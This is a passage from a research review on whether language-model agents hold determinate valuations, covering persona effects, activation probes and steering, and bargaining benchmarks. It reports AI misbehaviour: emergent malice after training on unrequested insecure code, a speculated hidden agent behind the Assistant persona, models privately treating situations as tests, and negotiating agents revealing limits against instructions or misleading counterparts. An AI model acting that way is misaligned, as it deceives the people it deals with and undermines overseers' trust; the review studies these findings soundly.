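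Comparing the scenarios for that question shows that changing the persona's name and gender changed how GPT-4.1 traded a partner's looks against income. As Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, the model chose a very attractive partner earning $70,000 over an average-looking one earning $90,000. As Kate, with the same looks and income and an equivalent choice, it chose the partner earning $90,000. The difference in looks was therefore worth more than $20,000 of a partner's income when the model answered as Peter, and less than that when it answered as Kate.

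Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first through abstract questions and then through 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at only about 0.2. The researchers then let it answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and discarded those answers, which raised the correlation to about 0.7. The preferences it stated when it was free not to choose therefore predicted its choices in the dilemmas much better.

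When the models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. That fall is hard to interpret, because some models were neutral so often that few choices remained to rank. It is still relevant to bargaining, where an agent that receives a final offer has to accept or refuse. The agent's answers will show a threshold even if it would have said it was indifferent over a wide range of prices.

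In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that the scenarios of Gu and colleagues were as hypothetical as the general questions, so nothing in them revealed a preference. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks, such as sorting 20 words or 40, or writing 20 crossword clues or 40, and then had to carry out the one they had picked. For a given amount of text, the models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. Given two questions to answer, they preferred explaining a concept to recommending a product. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67). Leaving out the models that strongly favoured the option in the first or second position weakened this trend somewhat.

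This is the best evidence so far that models have preferences of their own, because no user had asked for one task over the other. Wang and colleagues call the preferences "private" and argue that developers didn't train many of them on purpose. But they are hardly private in the economist's sense, since two models' rankings of question types typically correlated at about 0.79. The choices also didn't involve a price. The preferences might affect a price if an agent that avoids tedious work accepted a poor offer to end a long negotiation, but the experiments didn't include any negotiation.

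### Whose valuation it would be

The different choices of Peter and Kate suggest that a valuation may belong to a character. Similarly, when Mazeika and colleagues told models to be particular politicians, the utilities of politicians with different positions were less alike. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this idea to the ordinary assistant that answers when nobody has assigned a role.

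In their theory, the network learns to simulate many characters during the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. For example, to continue a story in which two colleagues want the same job, it has to model what each of them wants. According to the theory, the second stage, which uses dialogues between a user and an assistant, mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the character users deal with.

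The theory explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to add security flaws that users hadn't requested to their code, it began to express a wish to harm people when talking about subjects unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious character would sabotage code, so the training made the Assistant more like one. If the users in the training examples asked for flawed code, the model didn't become malicious, because writing it on request doesn't suggest bad character.

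If the theory is right, the 70 an agent will pay for a bicycle is a fact about the Assistant character, and a context that brings in a different character can change the price. This could explain the results with writing tasks. Nearly any character would rather save a life than receive money, but a Reddit poster and a schoolchild may differ over how much money they would give up to do so. The same Assistant may instead have been guessing what each kind of reader would want, a possibility Trhlik and colleagues leave open. An experimenter could separate the explanations by stating the user's preferences in full in every context. If the shifts disappeared, guesses about the user would be the more likely cause.

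Marks and colleagues are less sure whether anything besides the characters has aims. One extreme possibility is that the network is itself an agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Researchers often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Its valuation could stay the same whichever character it plays, and so be more determinate than any character's. But the Assistant's answers would then be poor evidence of that valuation, and a seller who had carefully measured the Assistant's price might still be wrong about the agent's.

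At the other extreme, the network computes what the characters do but has no preferences of its own, much as an operating system runs programs. In that case, there is no valuation behind the Assistant's for an inspector to uncover. The weights could simulate a stingy dealer and an eager collector, each with a price, and the context would determine which of them was bargaining. The Assistant's price could still be steady, as long as nothing in the conversation replaced the Assistant with another character.

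On an intermediate view, training might produce a simple mechanism that picks whichever character gets the best results. Marks and colleagues imagine one that switches characters to keep a user engaged, although no character has that goal. A mechanism that favoured closing deals could replace the dealer with the collector whenever talks stalled. The seller would then see the buyer's limit rise from 60 to 80, even though neither character's limit had changed.

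One of their experiments tests for preferences outside the Assistant's lines. They wrote a message in which a user promises one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and stopped the text just before the result. Heads meant a simple probability question, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect appeared across 50 versions of the test. Before the second stage of training, the network gave roughly even odds.

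Each view can explain this. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, or the Assistant's traits may leak into whatever the network writes. Other observations count against a strong version of the hidden-agent view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file, as a network trained only to predict text might do.

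Marks and colleagues say they are "genuinely uncertain" which view is closest to the truth. *The persona selection model*, a summary from Claude's developer, Anthropic, expresses confidence that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that it is complete or will last. The theory didn't seem to lose accuracy in 2025, when developers greatly expanded the second stage of training, but Marks and colleagues expect much further expansion to give networks more opportunity to develop aims that belong to no character.

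## Experiments on the network's internal activity

Marks and colleagues left open whether a language model's preferences belong to a character or to the network behind it, and the model's answers alone are unlikely to settle that. Researchers can also record an open-weight model's activations while it chooses between two options, and then alter them. They have found a signal that tracks which tasks a model prefers and, in one model, largely controls which task it picks, but nobody seems to have found such a signal for a price.

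### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of activations for every word or word fragment. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, each list has 5,376 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results:

```
predicted utility = w · x + b
```

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of coefficients and b is a constant. If there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.2 and a constant of 0.1, the predicted utility would be 0.9.

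To train the probe, researchers infer the model's utilities for many options from its choices, record its activations as it reads each option, and find the coefficients that best reproduce the utilities. With 5,376 coefficients and a few thousand options, a probe could reproduce almost any utilities, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large coefficients and test the probe on options they left out of training.

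Mazeika and colleagues trained probes of this kind on their 500 outcomes. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices did. This is evidence that the activations contain information about utility, but not that the model uses that information.

A probe can compute a bicycle's worth from its description even if the network never does, so researchers use steering to test whether the model relies on the information. The probe has one coefficient for each activation, so a researcher can add a positive multiple of the coefficients w to the activations while the model reads an option, which always raises the probe's prediction. If the model also starts to choose that option more often, the direction w affects its choices.

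### A direction that predicts and controls choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, carried out both steps. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They showed Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B two tasks at a time, let each model choose which one to complete, and fitted utilities to the choices using Mazeika and colleagues' method. They trained a probe on 4,000 of the tasks, used 1,000 to set the penalty on large coefficients and kept 1,000 for testing.

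On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A probe could do well here just by recognising the topic. If a model likes maths, activations that identify a maths problem will predict its choices even if they don't represent how much it likes anything. On topics missing from the training data, the correlations fell only to 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

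As another check, Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on the output of a separate text encoder, a network that turns a text into numbers summarising its content. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a simpler encoder and found a correlation of 0.35 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma and 0.63 for Gemma before its training as an assistant. They acknowledge that the text encoder is an imperfect control, because its probe learned from the same utilities and may have picked up some evaluative information too.

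Better evidence comes from changing the model's preferences while the task stays the same, because the scores of a probe that detected only topics would not change. When the prompt included "you adore cheese" or its opposite, Gemma's choices of cheese-related tasks changed, and the probe's scores for those tasks changed with them (r = 0.95). Another experiment used ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence about an interest. Out of 50 tasks, the one that matched the interest had the largest gain in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

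For the steering test, the researchers added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for the words of one task and subtracted it for the words of the other. They used 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. At the strongest setting, the change was 6% of the activations' average size. Gemma chose a task about 99% of the time when steering favoured it and about 1% of the time when steering opposed it. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

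The researchers chose that maximum after seeing the results, so the exact figures are exploratory. The earlier report found a shift of only about 17% on tasks where the choice was already close. It used a direction from layer 31 of 62, where the probe predicted preferences best, but Gilg and colleagues found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference.

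### The same direction in different characters

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the direction belongs to the default assistant or to any character the model plays. They told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a character who takes pleasure in suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They then had it process 500 harmful requests with answers that fulfilled them, and 500 harmless requests on the same topics.

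The probe scored the harmful texts 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher for the evil persona. The text encoder's probe scored the harmful texts lower for both, so the reversal isn't simply due to the presence of the persona's description. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the gap narrowed but didn't reverse.

The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. If the probe tracked only the assistant's preferences, its predictions should have correlated with the evil persona's choices at about the same level. They correlated at 0.24. This is a real improvement, but the correlation is weak, and the earlier report found −0.16 for the same character, so the result may depend on details of the method. The probe was also trained on each of seven characters and tested on each of the others. Across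 all 42 combinations, it did better than the similarity of the two characters' utilities would predict.

Steering transferred more clearly. The direction learned from the assistant moved the choices of six other characters from about 5% to about 95% on average. It could even make the evil persona pick a harmless task over a harmful one. This counts against the idea that the direction only makes the model follow its persona's description more closely.

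If one agent with its own preferences were playing all the characters, those preferences might show up in every character's activations. Gilg and colleagues looked for this in the probes' errors. A probe trained on a contrarian and applied to a lazy character, for example, might err towards the contrarian's preferences or towards the assistant's. The errors were mainly towards the preferences of the character used in training. After the researchers accounted for both characters in each test, the predictions resembled the assistant's preferences no more than they resembled those of several other characters, such as a mathematician. Gilg and colleagues conclude that they found no clear persona-independent signal.

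The test was designed to find a hidden agent whose preferences resemble the assistant's. It could have missed an agent with quite different preferences, or one that didn't influence choices between ordinary tasks. The result therefore casts doubt on the idea of one agent behind the masks but doesn't refute it.

These characters all came from prompts, but training a character into the weights can make a probe useless. After the researchers retrained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and a probe trained on the sadist correlated with the assistant's preferences at 0.05. In a smaller Llama model with characters trained into its weights, probes transferred to some extent. A seller who calibrated a probe on the public version of a model therefore couldn't count on it to work on a buyer's customised copy.

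### Stored machinery and computed values

In these experiments, the weights stayed the same when Gemma went from the assistant to Damien Kross, or when one sentence of a biography changed. The scores changed because the network computed different activations from different text. The probe's score can be written as

```
score(item, context) = w · f(item, context) + b
```

where f is the calculation that the weights carry out on the item and its context. The weights contain the method of evaluation, and the value exists only once there is a context to apply it to.

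A taxi meter works in a similar way. Someone who opens a parked taxi's meter can find the rate per kilometre and the starting charge, but not the fare for a journey that hasn't happened. Taxi journeys still have definite fares, even though the meter doesn't store them.

The experiments don't support the idea of a price stored in the weights, because one sentence about cheese can reorder the model's preferences among tasks, and a fixed list of how much it liked each task wouldn't change that way. But they don't suggest that the model lacks valuations. In a given context, Gemma has a signal that predicts its choices among thousands of tasks, and changing the signal changes the choices. For a representationalist, who thinks that a desire is an internal state with the right content and influence, this signal is a reasonable candidate for a desire.

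Whether a computed value is determinate depends on how much it changes with the context. A program that always sets its limit at 80% of a bicycle's list price stores no limit for any particular bicycle, yet its valuations are as definite as those of a program with the line "limit = 70". A network could likewise compute the same value for a bicycle in every context. Gemma's preferences are steady in its default role, where utilities measured with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" correlated at 0.975 with those measured without it, but they vary greatly between personas. Finding that a network computes values internally therefore doesn't establish whether those values are determinate, so behavioural experiments with different tasks and personas are still necessary.

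Gilg and colleagues also have tentative evidence about when Gemma reaches a decision. They ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the marker that ends the user's message from one run into the other. This changed the choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. Copying a single layer worked best between layers 28 and 34 and had almost no effect from layer 35 onward. In a smaller version of the experiment, the choice changed 84% of the time with the original tasks but only 31% when the second run had two unrelated tasks. The activations at the marker therefore seem to carry both the position and the identity of the chosen option before Gemma starts its answer.

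An inspector who had an agent's context as well as its weights could therefore recompute these activations and read them at the right point.

### Signals that can be read but don't control

When the preference direction was removed from its activations, Gemma still made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. The simplest explanation, according to Gilg and colleagues, is that the choice also depends on many other directions. So although steering shows that the preference direction can control a choice, an inspector who watched only this direction might miss much of what an agent bases its decisions on.

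Steering moved choices by only six percentage points in Qwen, compared with 94 in Gemma, although the probe predicted preferences better in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.95 at the layer tested. Much stronger steering moved Qwen's choices by 17 points at most. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also processes each word with only some of its parts, which can make steering along one direction less effective, so other methods might succeed.

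People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for a direction in the internal activity of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, that distinguishes settled from unsettled results. They found one that also worked on new prompts. They then steered the model along this direction while it chose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs on each of 648 prompts.

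The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs under steering in either direction, and the median change was zero. If the direction had controlled risk-taking, opposite steering should have had opposite effects. The steering may have been too weak, however, or the model too limited. When asked directly whether results were settled, the model did little better than chance, and steering shifted its answers only slightly. The experiment shows that researchers can detect a distinction in a model's internal activity even when the model makes little use of it, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable model would do.

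Studies of time preference have mixed results. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell short-term from long-term choices in Qwen3 4B. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. Steering had a weaker effect at that layer and worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. As in Gemma, the model turned information about the options into a choice around the end of the user's message.

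The same model had trouble applying what it represented. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and another that paid more in ten years. When they set a deadline that only the six-month investment could meet, the model still picked the ten-year one about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. A probe that found a clear representation of time in this model would therefore be a misleading guide to how sensibly it would invest.

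Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, come closest to steering a price threshold. They found a direction in Qwen3 32B that separates short-term from long-term answers to questions that weren't about trading money now for money later. They then asked the model whether a user should take a sum now or a larger sum after a delay of between an hour and ten years. They varied the later sum to find the point at which the model's answer switched.

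Without steering, the average switching point was 2.67 times the immediate sum, so $100 now was worth about $267 later. Steering towards the short term raised the later amount to about $834, and steering towards the long term lowered it to $112. Changing the activations can therefore shift a monetary threshold. But the change was very large, between about a third and two thirds of the activations' usual size, and the steering direction may also have carried differences in urgency or abstraction. The model therefore doesn't necessarily represent the threshold along that direction.

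| Model | Quantity | How well a probe read it | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Preference between tasks | Correlation of 0.87 | Choice moved from 1% to 99% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Preference between tasks | Correlation of 0.95 | Choice moved by 17 points at most |
| Gemma 3 4B | Settled or unsettled result | Separated new prompts | Median bet unchanged |
| Qwen3 4B | Short-term or long-term | 99.2% correct | Odds multiplied by 3.4 |
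| Qwen3 32B | Short-term or long-term | 96% correct | Switching point moved from 8.34 to 1.12 |

In this table, how well a probe can read a model's internal activity is a poor guide to how much intervening on that activity changes the model's behavior. Of the two probes for task preferences, the one with the higher correlation belongs to the model whose choices moved far less.

### Directions that change meaning during a conversation

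A probe that works at the beginning of a long negotiation may not work at the end. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using Gemma 3 27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues steered. They trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. To make it more robust, they included examples in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers.

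They then inserted a prewritten conversation in which the assistant makes increasingly strong claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. At the start of the conversation, the probe scored true answers to questions about these claims above false ones, but by the end it scored the false ones higher. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 78% to zero. Its answers to basic science questions stayed mostly correct, and the probe still scored true answers to those questions above false ones.

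In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores reversed as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories changed the scores much less. Lampinen and colleagues think that the activations adapt to the role the model is playing, which is consistent with the persona results. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models may be more prone to them.

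The effect of steering can also reverse. One direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" without any earlier conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the conversation about chakras. With a conversation about consciousness, steering had the same effect before and after. The researchers tested only a few conversations, some of them deliberately strange, and none involved bargaining.

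An observer can check a truth probe against the facts when it reverses, but there is no such independent standard for preferences. Suppose a probe's score for the bicycle drops after 20 messages of haggling. The agent may now value the bicycle less, or the direction the probe measures may no longer represent the agent's valuation. To find out, a researcher would have to measure the agent's choices again at that point in the conversation. Gilg and colleagues did this for different personas, but not over a long negotiation.

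### From tasks to prices

None of the tasks in Gilg and colleagues' experiment had a price. The utilities also have no natural unit, so a score of 1.3 for a bicycle would not give its value in dollars.

To turn scores into prices, a researcher could include sums of money among the options and look for the sum with the same score as the bicycle. If the bicycle matched $70, the agent should buy at $65 and refuse at $75. The researcher would then raise the bicycle's score by steering and test whether the highest price the agent accepted also rose. No published study seems to have done this, or to have trained a probe on an agent's price limit or willingness to pay. Reusens and colleagues, who estimated what models would pay for hotel features, used only the models' choices.

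Such a probe could instead pick up another number from the context, such as the seller's last offer. If the instructions include "pay no more than 70", the activations will almost certainly contain information about the 70, because it is in the model's input. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a probe accounted for 80% of the variation in the intensity of pain in a set of choices. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* also tested how well a simple count of words could distinguish pain from pleasure. A price probe would need a similar baseline and a steering test.

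In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ruled out the influence of wording. They gave a model two meaningless "zones" and steered its activations in a positive or negative direction while it processed one of them. They then switched off the steering and let the model choose between the zones. It tended to prefer the zone with the positive association, and stronger steering had a larger effect. This held even when the visible text was identical and only the activations saved from earlier in the conversation differed.

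The effect was nearly absent before the model was trained as an assistant and emerged during a stage that teaches it to favour some answers over others. This suggests that such training helps connect internal evaluations with choices. The effect also means that a complete transcript may not explain an agent's decision if someone has altered its activations. Without such interference, the activations can be recomputed from the weights and the text.

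### What researchers can read today

Probes can only detect a quantity that the researcher has already thought of. Newer methods describe activations without the researcher having to choose a quantity first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both copies were rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction was. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

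This method might describe a bargaining agent's activation as "the buyer could go higher". That would be useful to a seller, but training rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not directly for being true. Someone would still have to check the description another way, such as by changing the activation and seeing whether the agent's offers changed.

Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its decisions, and major research teams no longer make this their main aim. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months.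 One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

Lindsey adds that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Monitors and investigations can both be useful without exact measurements. But a seller who wants to know whether a buyer's agent will pay at most 70 or 75 needs a more precise measurement, and for now would learn more by making the agent an offer than by examining its internal activity.

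## Bargaining experiments in which the price limit is supplied

Most researchers who study bargaining agents draw a price limit at random, write it into the agent's instructions and measure how well the agent bargains with it. They don't ask what the item is worth to the model. The limit is precise, but it belongs to the agent's principal and isn't in the model's weights. The agent may treat it as its own valuation, as a rule to obey, or as one hint among several, and its behaviour helps to show which.

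### How researchers supply the limit

Bergemann and colleagues took 2,332 products from Craigslist and Amazon, each with a low and a high market price. If a bicycle's low price is 50 and its high price is 100, their software draws the seller's limit between 30 and 45 and the buyer's between 20 and 105. The instructions forbid any deal at a loss and tell the agent to recall its limit and calculate its gain before each decision. Agents make binding offers through commands separate from their chat messages, so the software can record every price without interpreting the conversation.

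*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method in a test called TERMS-Bench. The researchers give the agent a limit it must not cross and let it choose how to bargain. The opponent is a program whose limit, urgency and attitude the researchers know. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them.

### How often agents cross it

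Bergemann and colleagues tested five models from 2025: DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over 400 products where a deal was possible and 200 where none was, because the seller's limit was above the buyer's, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

When a deal was possible, every model crossed its price limit less than 1% of the time. When no deal was possible, buyers crossed theirs at most 0.4% of the time, and sellers did so between 0% (o3) and 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of the time.

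How often sellers went below their limits depended strongly on the buyer. The percentages work out to 55 such sales in 5,000 negotiations, and o3 was the buyer in 50 of the 55. GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Neither did so with any of the other four buyers, so a test without o3 would have suggested that both always kept to their limits.

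A seller can also learn to push a buyer past its price limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to earn as much as possible as a seller. In one version of the experiment, the buyer was a copy of the model without this training, and the average price it paid was above its limit.

Newer models do better in TERMS-Bench, where Zhang and colleagues tested 13, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each took part in 600 negotiations in which no price could meet both sides' limits. Twelve never closed a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus closed one. The benchmark also counts invalid actions and offers outside the permitted price range as serious errors. Seven models made no serious errors, and the rest had error rates of at most 2.06%. One version of the opponent bargains hard and sends messages meant to pressure the agent. But every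 version follows a fixed formula, so the low rates don't establish that the newer models would hold out against an opponent as skilled as o3.

Older and smaller models are much less reliable. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave nine models a budget as buyers and a wholesale cost as sellers. Qwen2.5 7B went over budget almost 12% of the time. Models went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price.

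### Limits that the agent has to calculate

An agent given a limit of 70 can easily compare a price with it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), the agents have to work out their own limits. A buyer and a seller negotiate both the quantity of a product and the total payment. Their instructions include the profit formulas and require them to reject any contract with an expected loss, but don't state the payment at which a loss begins.

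Each unit costs the seller 30 to make, so the seller needs at least 2,400 for 80 units. The buyer resells each unit for 60, which would bring in 4,800 if every unit sold. But suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. Some units go unsold when demand is low, so the buyer can expect to sell 80 − 0.4 × 10 = 76 units, worth about 4,560. A buyer that agrees to pay 4,700 has exceeded its limit, perhaps without detecting it.

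Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, the strongest three (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) never agreed to a loss-making contract, while the weakest three agreed to one in 19.2% of cases. Most of those failures came from GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 14B, the only two models that don't reason at length before answering. They are also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. Buyers made most of the mistakes, as one would expect, since their calculation was harder.

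| Study | Models | Breach | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Five from 2025 | Selling below the limit when no deal is possible | 0% to 2.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Thirteen, mostly newer | Closing a deal when none is possible | 0% to 0.17% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nine, mostly older | Paying more than the budget | 0.36% to 11.76% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nine, mostly older | Selling below cost | 0.31% to 7.91% |
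| Liang and Xu | Strongest three | Agreeing to an expected loss | 0% |
| Liang and Xu | Middle three | Agreeing to an expected loss | 0.6% |
| Liang and Xu | Weakest three | Agreeing to an expected loss | 19.2% |

A principal can enforce the limit outside the model with one line of ordinary code that blocks every purchase above 70. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check of this kind for weaker models. The model and code together then have a fixed maximum price, but the model still determines which prices below 70 the agent accepts.

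### Estimating the effective threshold

The effective threshold is the price at which an agent switches from accepting to refusing, and it can differ from the limit in the agent's instructions. The switch is usually gradual because the same agent may answer differently on each run, so a natural definition of the threshold is the price that the agent accepts half the time.

An experimenter can estimate it by fixing everything in the context except the seller's latest price, then running the agent many times at each of several prices. Suppose a buyer's agent with a supplied limit of 70 answers as follows.

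| Price | Acceptances in 20 runs | Logarithm of acceptances ÷ refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 15 | 1.1 |
| 66 | 10 | 0 |
| 68 | 5 | −1.1 |
| 70 | 2 | −2.2 |
| 72 | 1 | −2.9 |

The numbers in the last column fall by about 0.5 for every unit of price, so a logistic curve fits well:

```
P(accept at price p) = 1 / (1 + e^((p − t) / s))
```

Here t is the effective threshold and s measures how gradual the switch is. The best fit has t close to 66 and s close to 2. This agent's threshold is 4 below its limit, yet it once accepted 72, which its instructions forbid. An agent can be too strict on average and still occasionally break its limit, so the threshold and the breach rate need to be measured separately.

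Ruling out rare breaches takes many runs. If the agent had refused a price of 72 in all 20 runs, its true rate of acceptance could still plausibly be as high as 14%. It would take about 300 refusals in a row to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%.

The experimenter should also choose the prices at random instead of taking them from ordinary negotiations. In an ordinary negotiation, a seller may come down to 64 only after the buyer has refused several higher prices. The buyers who receive that offer are therefore disproportionately stubborn, and their answers would make the typical threshold look too low.

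### Holding out and giving way

If the agent refuses 65 with a limit of 70, it hasn't necessarily misunderstood its instructions. Suppose it expects an 80% chance that the seller will come down to 60 in the next round and a 20% chance that the talks will end. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, while accepting 65 gains only 5. The agent should refuse any price above 62, although its limit is still 70.

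Accepting 72 cannot be justified in the same way, because it costs the principal 2 and walking away costs nothing, whatever the agent expects to happen next. Accepting a price beyond the limit is therefore a breach, while refusing a price within it is ambiguous.

The simulated opponent in TERMS-Bench illustrates this well because Zhang and colleagues publish its formula. It never accepts a price beyond its limit, so its breach rate is zero. Within the limit, its probability of acceptance follows a logistic curve that rises with its gain and its urgency and falls with the time remaining, with adjustments for how the other side has been conceding. With a limit of 70, it may therefore reject 65 in the first round and accept 65 in the last, so its effective threshold moves even though its limit stays the same.

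To test whether the agent is waiting for a better price, an experimenter can truthfully tell it that no more offers will follow and measure the threshold again. If the threshold rises from 62 to 70, the agent was holding out. If the agent still refuses 68, it may want a minimum gain or object to an unequal split. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites several studies in which language models, like people, refused low offers in games where refusing left them with nothing.

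Changing the limit helps show where the agent's threshold comes from. If lowering the limit from 70 to 60, with everything else the same, also lowers the threshold at the final offer by 10, the agent is relaying its principal's number. If the threshold falls by only 5, something else must contribute, such as the price the model expects for a used bicycle. The negotiation benchmarks always supply either a limit or a way to calculate one, so they don't show where an agent would stop without either.

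### Whether the agent bargains as if the limit were its own

An agent that never crosses its limit may still be a poor representative. Someone who really valued a bicycle at 70 would try to pay much less and would usually keep the 70 secret. Models that cross their limits about equally often differ greatly in both respects.

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, all the models negotiated over the same products with the same price limits. As buyers, o3 kept 47% of the gains from trade on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 24%. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but closed the fewest deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit and kept 77% of the gains. The weights had a large influence on how the agent used the limit supplied in its instructions.

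Training can change how a model bargains. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on transcripts of negotiations by a stronger model. This roughly doubled the small models' share of the gains, but they closed fewer deals. A second stage, which rewarded the models based on the results of their own negotiations, brought the number of deals back up but reduced their share.

Zhu and colleagues varied the budget for the same product, from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. Buyers with larger budgets bargained less aggressively. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between budget levels, and buyers whose budgets covered the retail price tended to accept as soon as the price was within budget. Part of the difference in discounts may arise simply because a buyer with a small budget can only complete a purchase at a low price.

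Offering more when the budget is larger could also be partly good strategy for an agent that takes its budget to be its valuation, since buyers with higher limits offer more in the game that Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed. But treating the budget as a valuation is a mistake, because a principal with 120 in the bank doesn't value a bicycle at 120 if a shop sells it for 100. Yet several of the older models sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget, which they had been instructed not to reveal unless necessary.

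Sellers also reveal their limits. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer's limit was $235,000 and the seller's was $225,000. Sellers that ran on GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini often disclosed their limit early, against their instructions. People in the same negotiation typically settled at $230,000. With GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4o mini on both sides, the median price was $225,000, which left the seller no gain. A sale at that price does not breach the seller's limit, so a count of breaches would miss this poor result.

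More recent models are more likely to mislead the other side about their limits than to reveal them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 9B on cheap goods such as rice and soap. GPT-5.2 also rated all the agents' honesty about their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. When only one side knew both limits, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on average, close to the rating for statements that are misleading but technically true. In one sale, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed that its lowest price was about $1 higher than it really was. The two studies used different instructions and goods, so the newer models may not be the only reason for the difference.

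The same experiment shows that a limit alone doesn't determine how far an agent will concede. When both sides knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers kept 52% of the gains. They kept 70% when they didn't know the seller's limit, and 32% when they knew it but the seller didn't know theirs. The other four models showed the same pattern. Agents that had to guess the other side's limit opened with bolder offers, while agents that knew it conceded more. To predict how far a buyer will concede, a seller would therefore need to know both the buyer's limit and what the buyer knows about the seller's.

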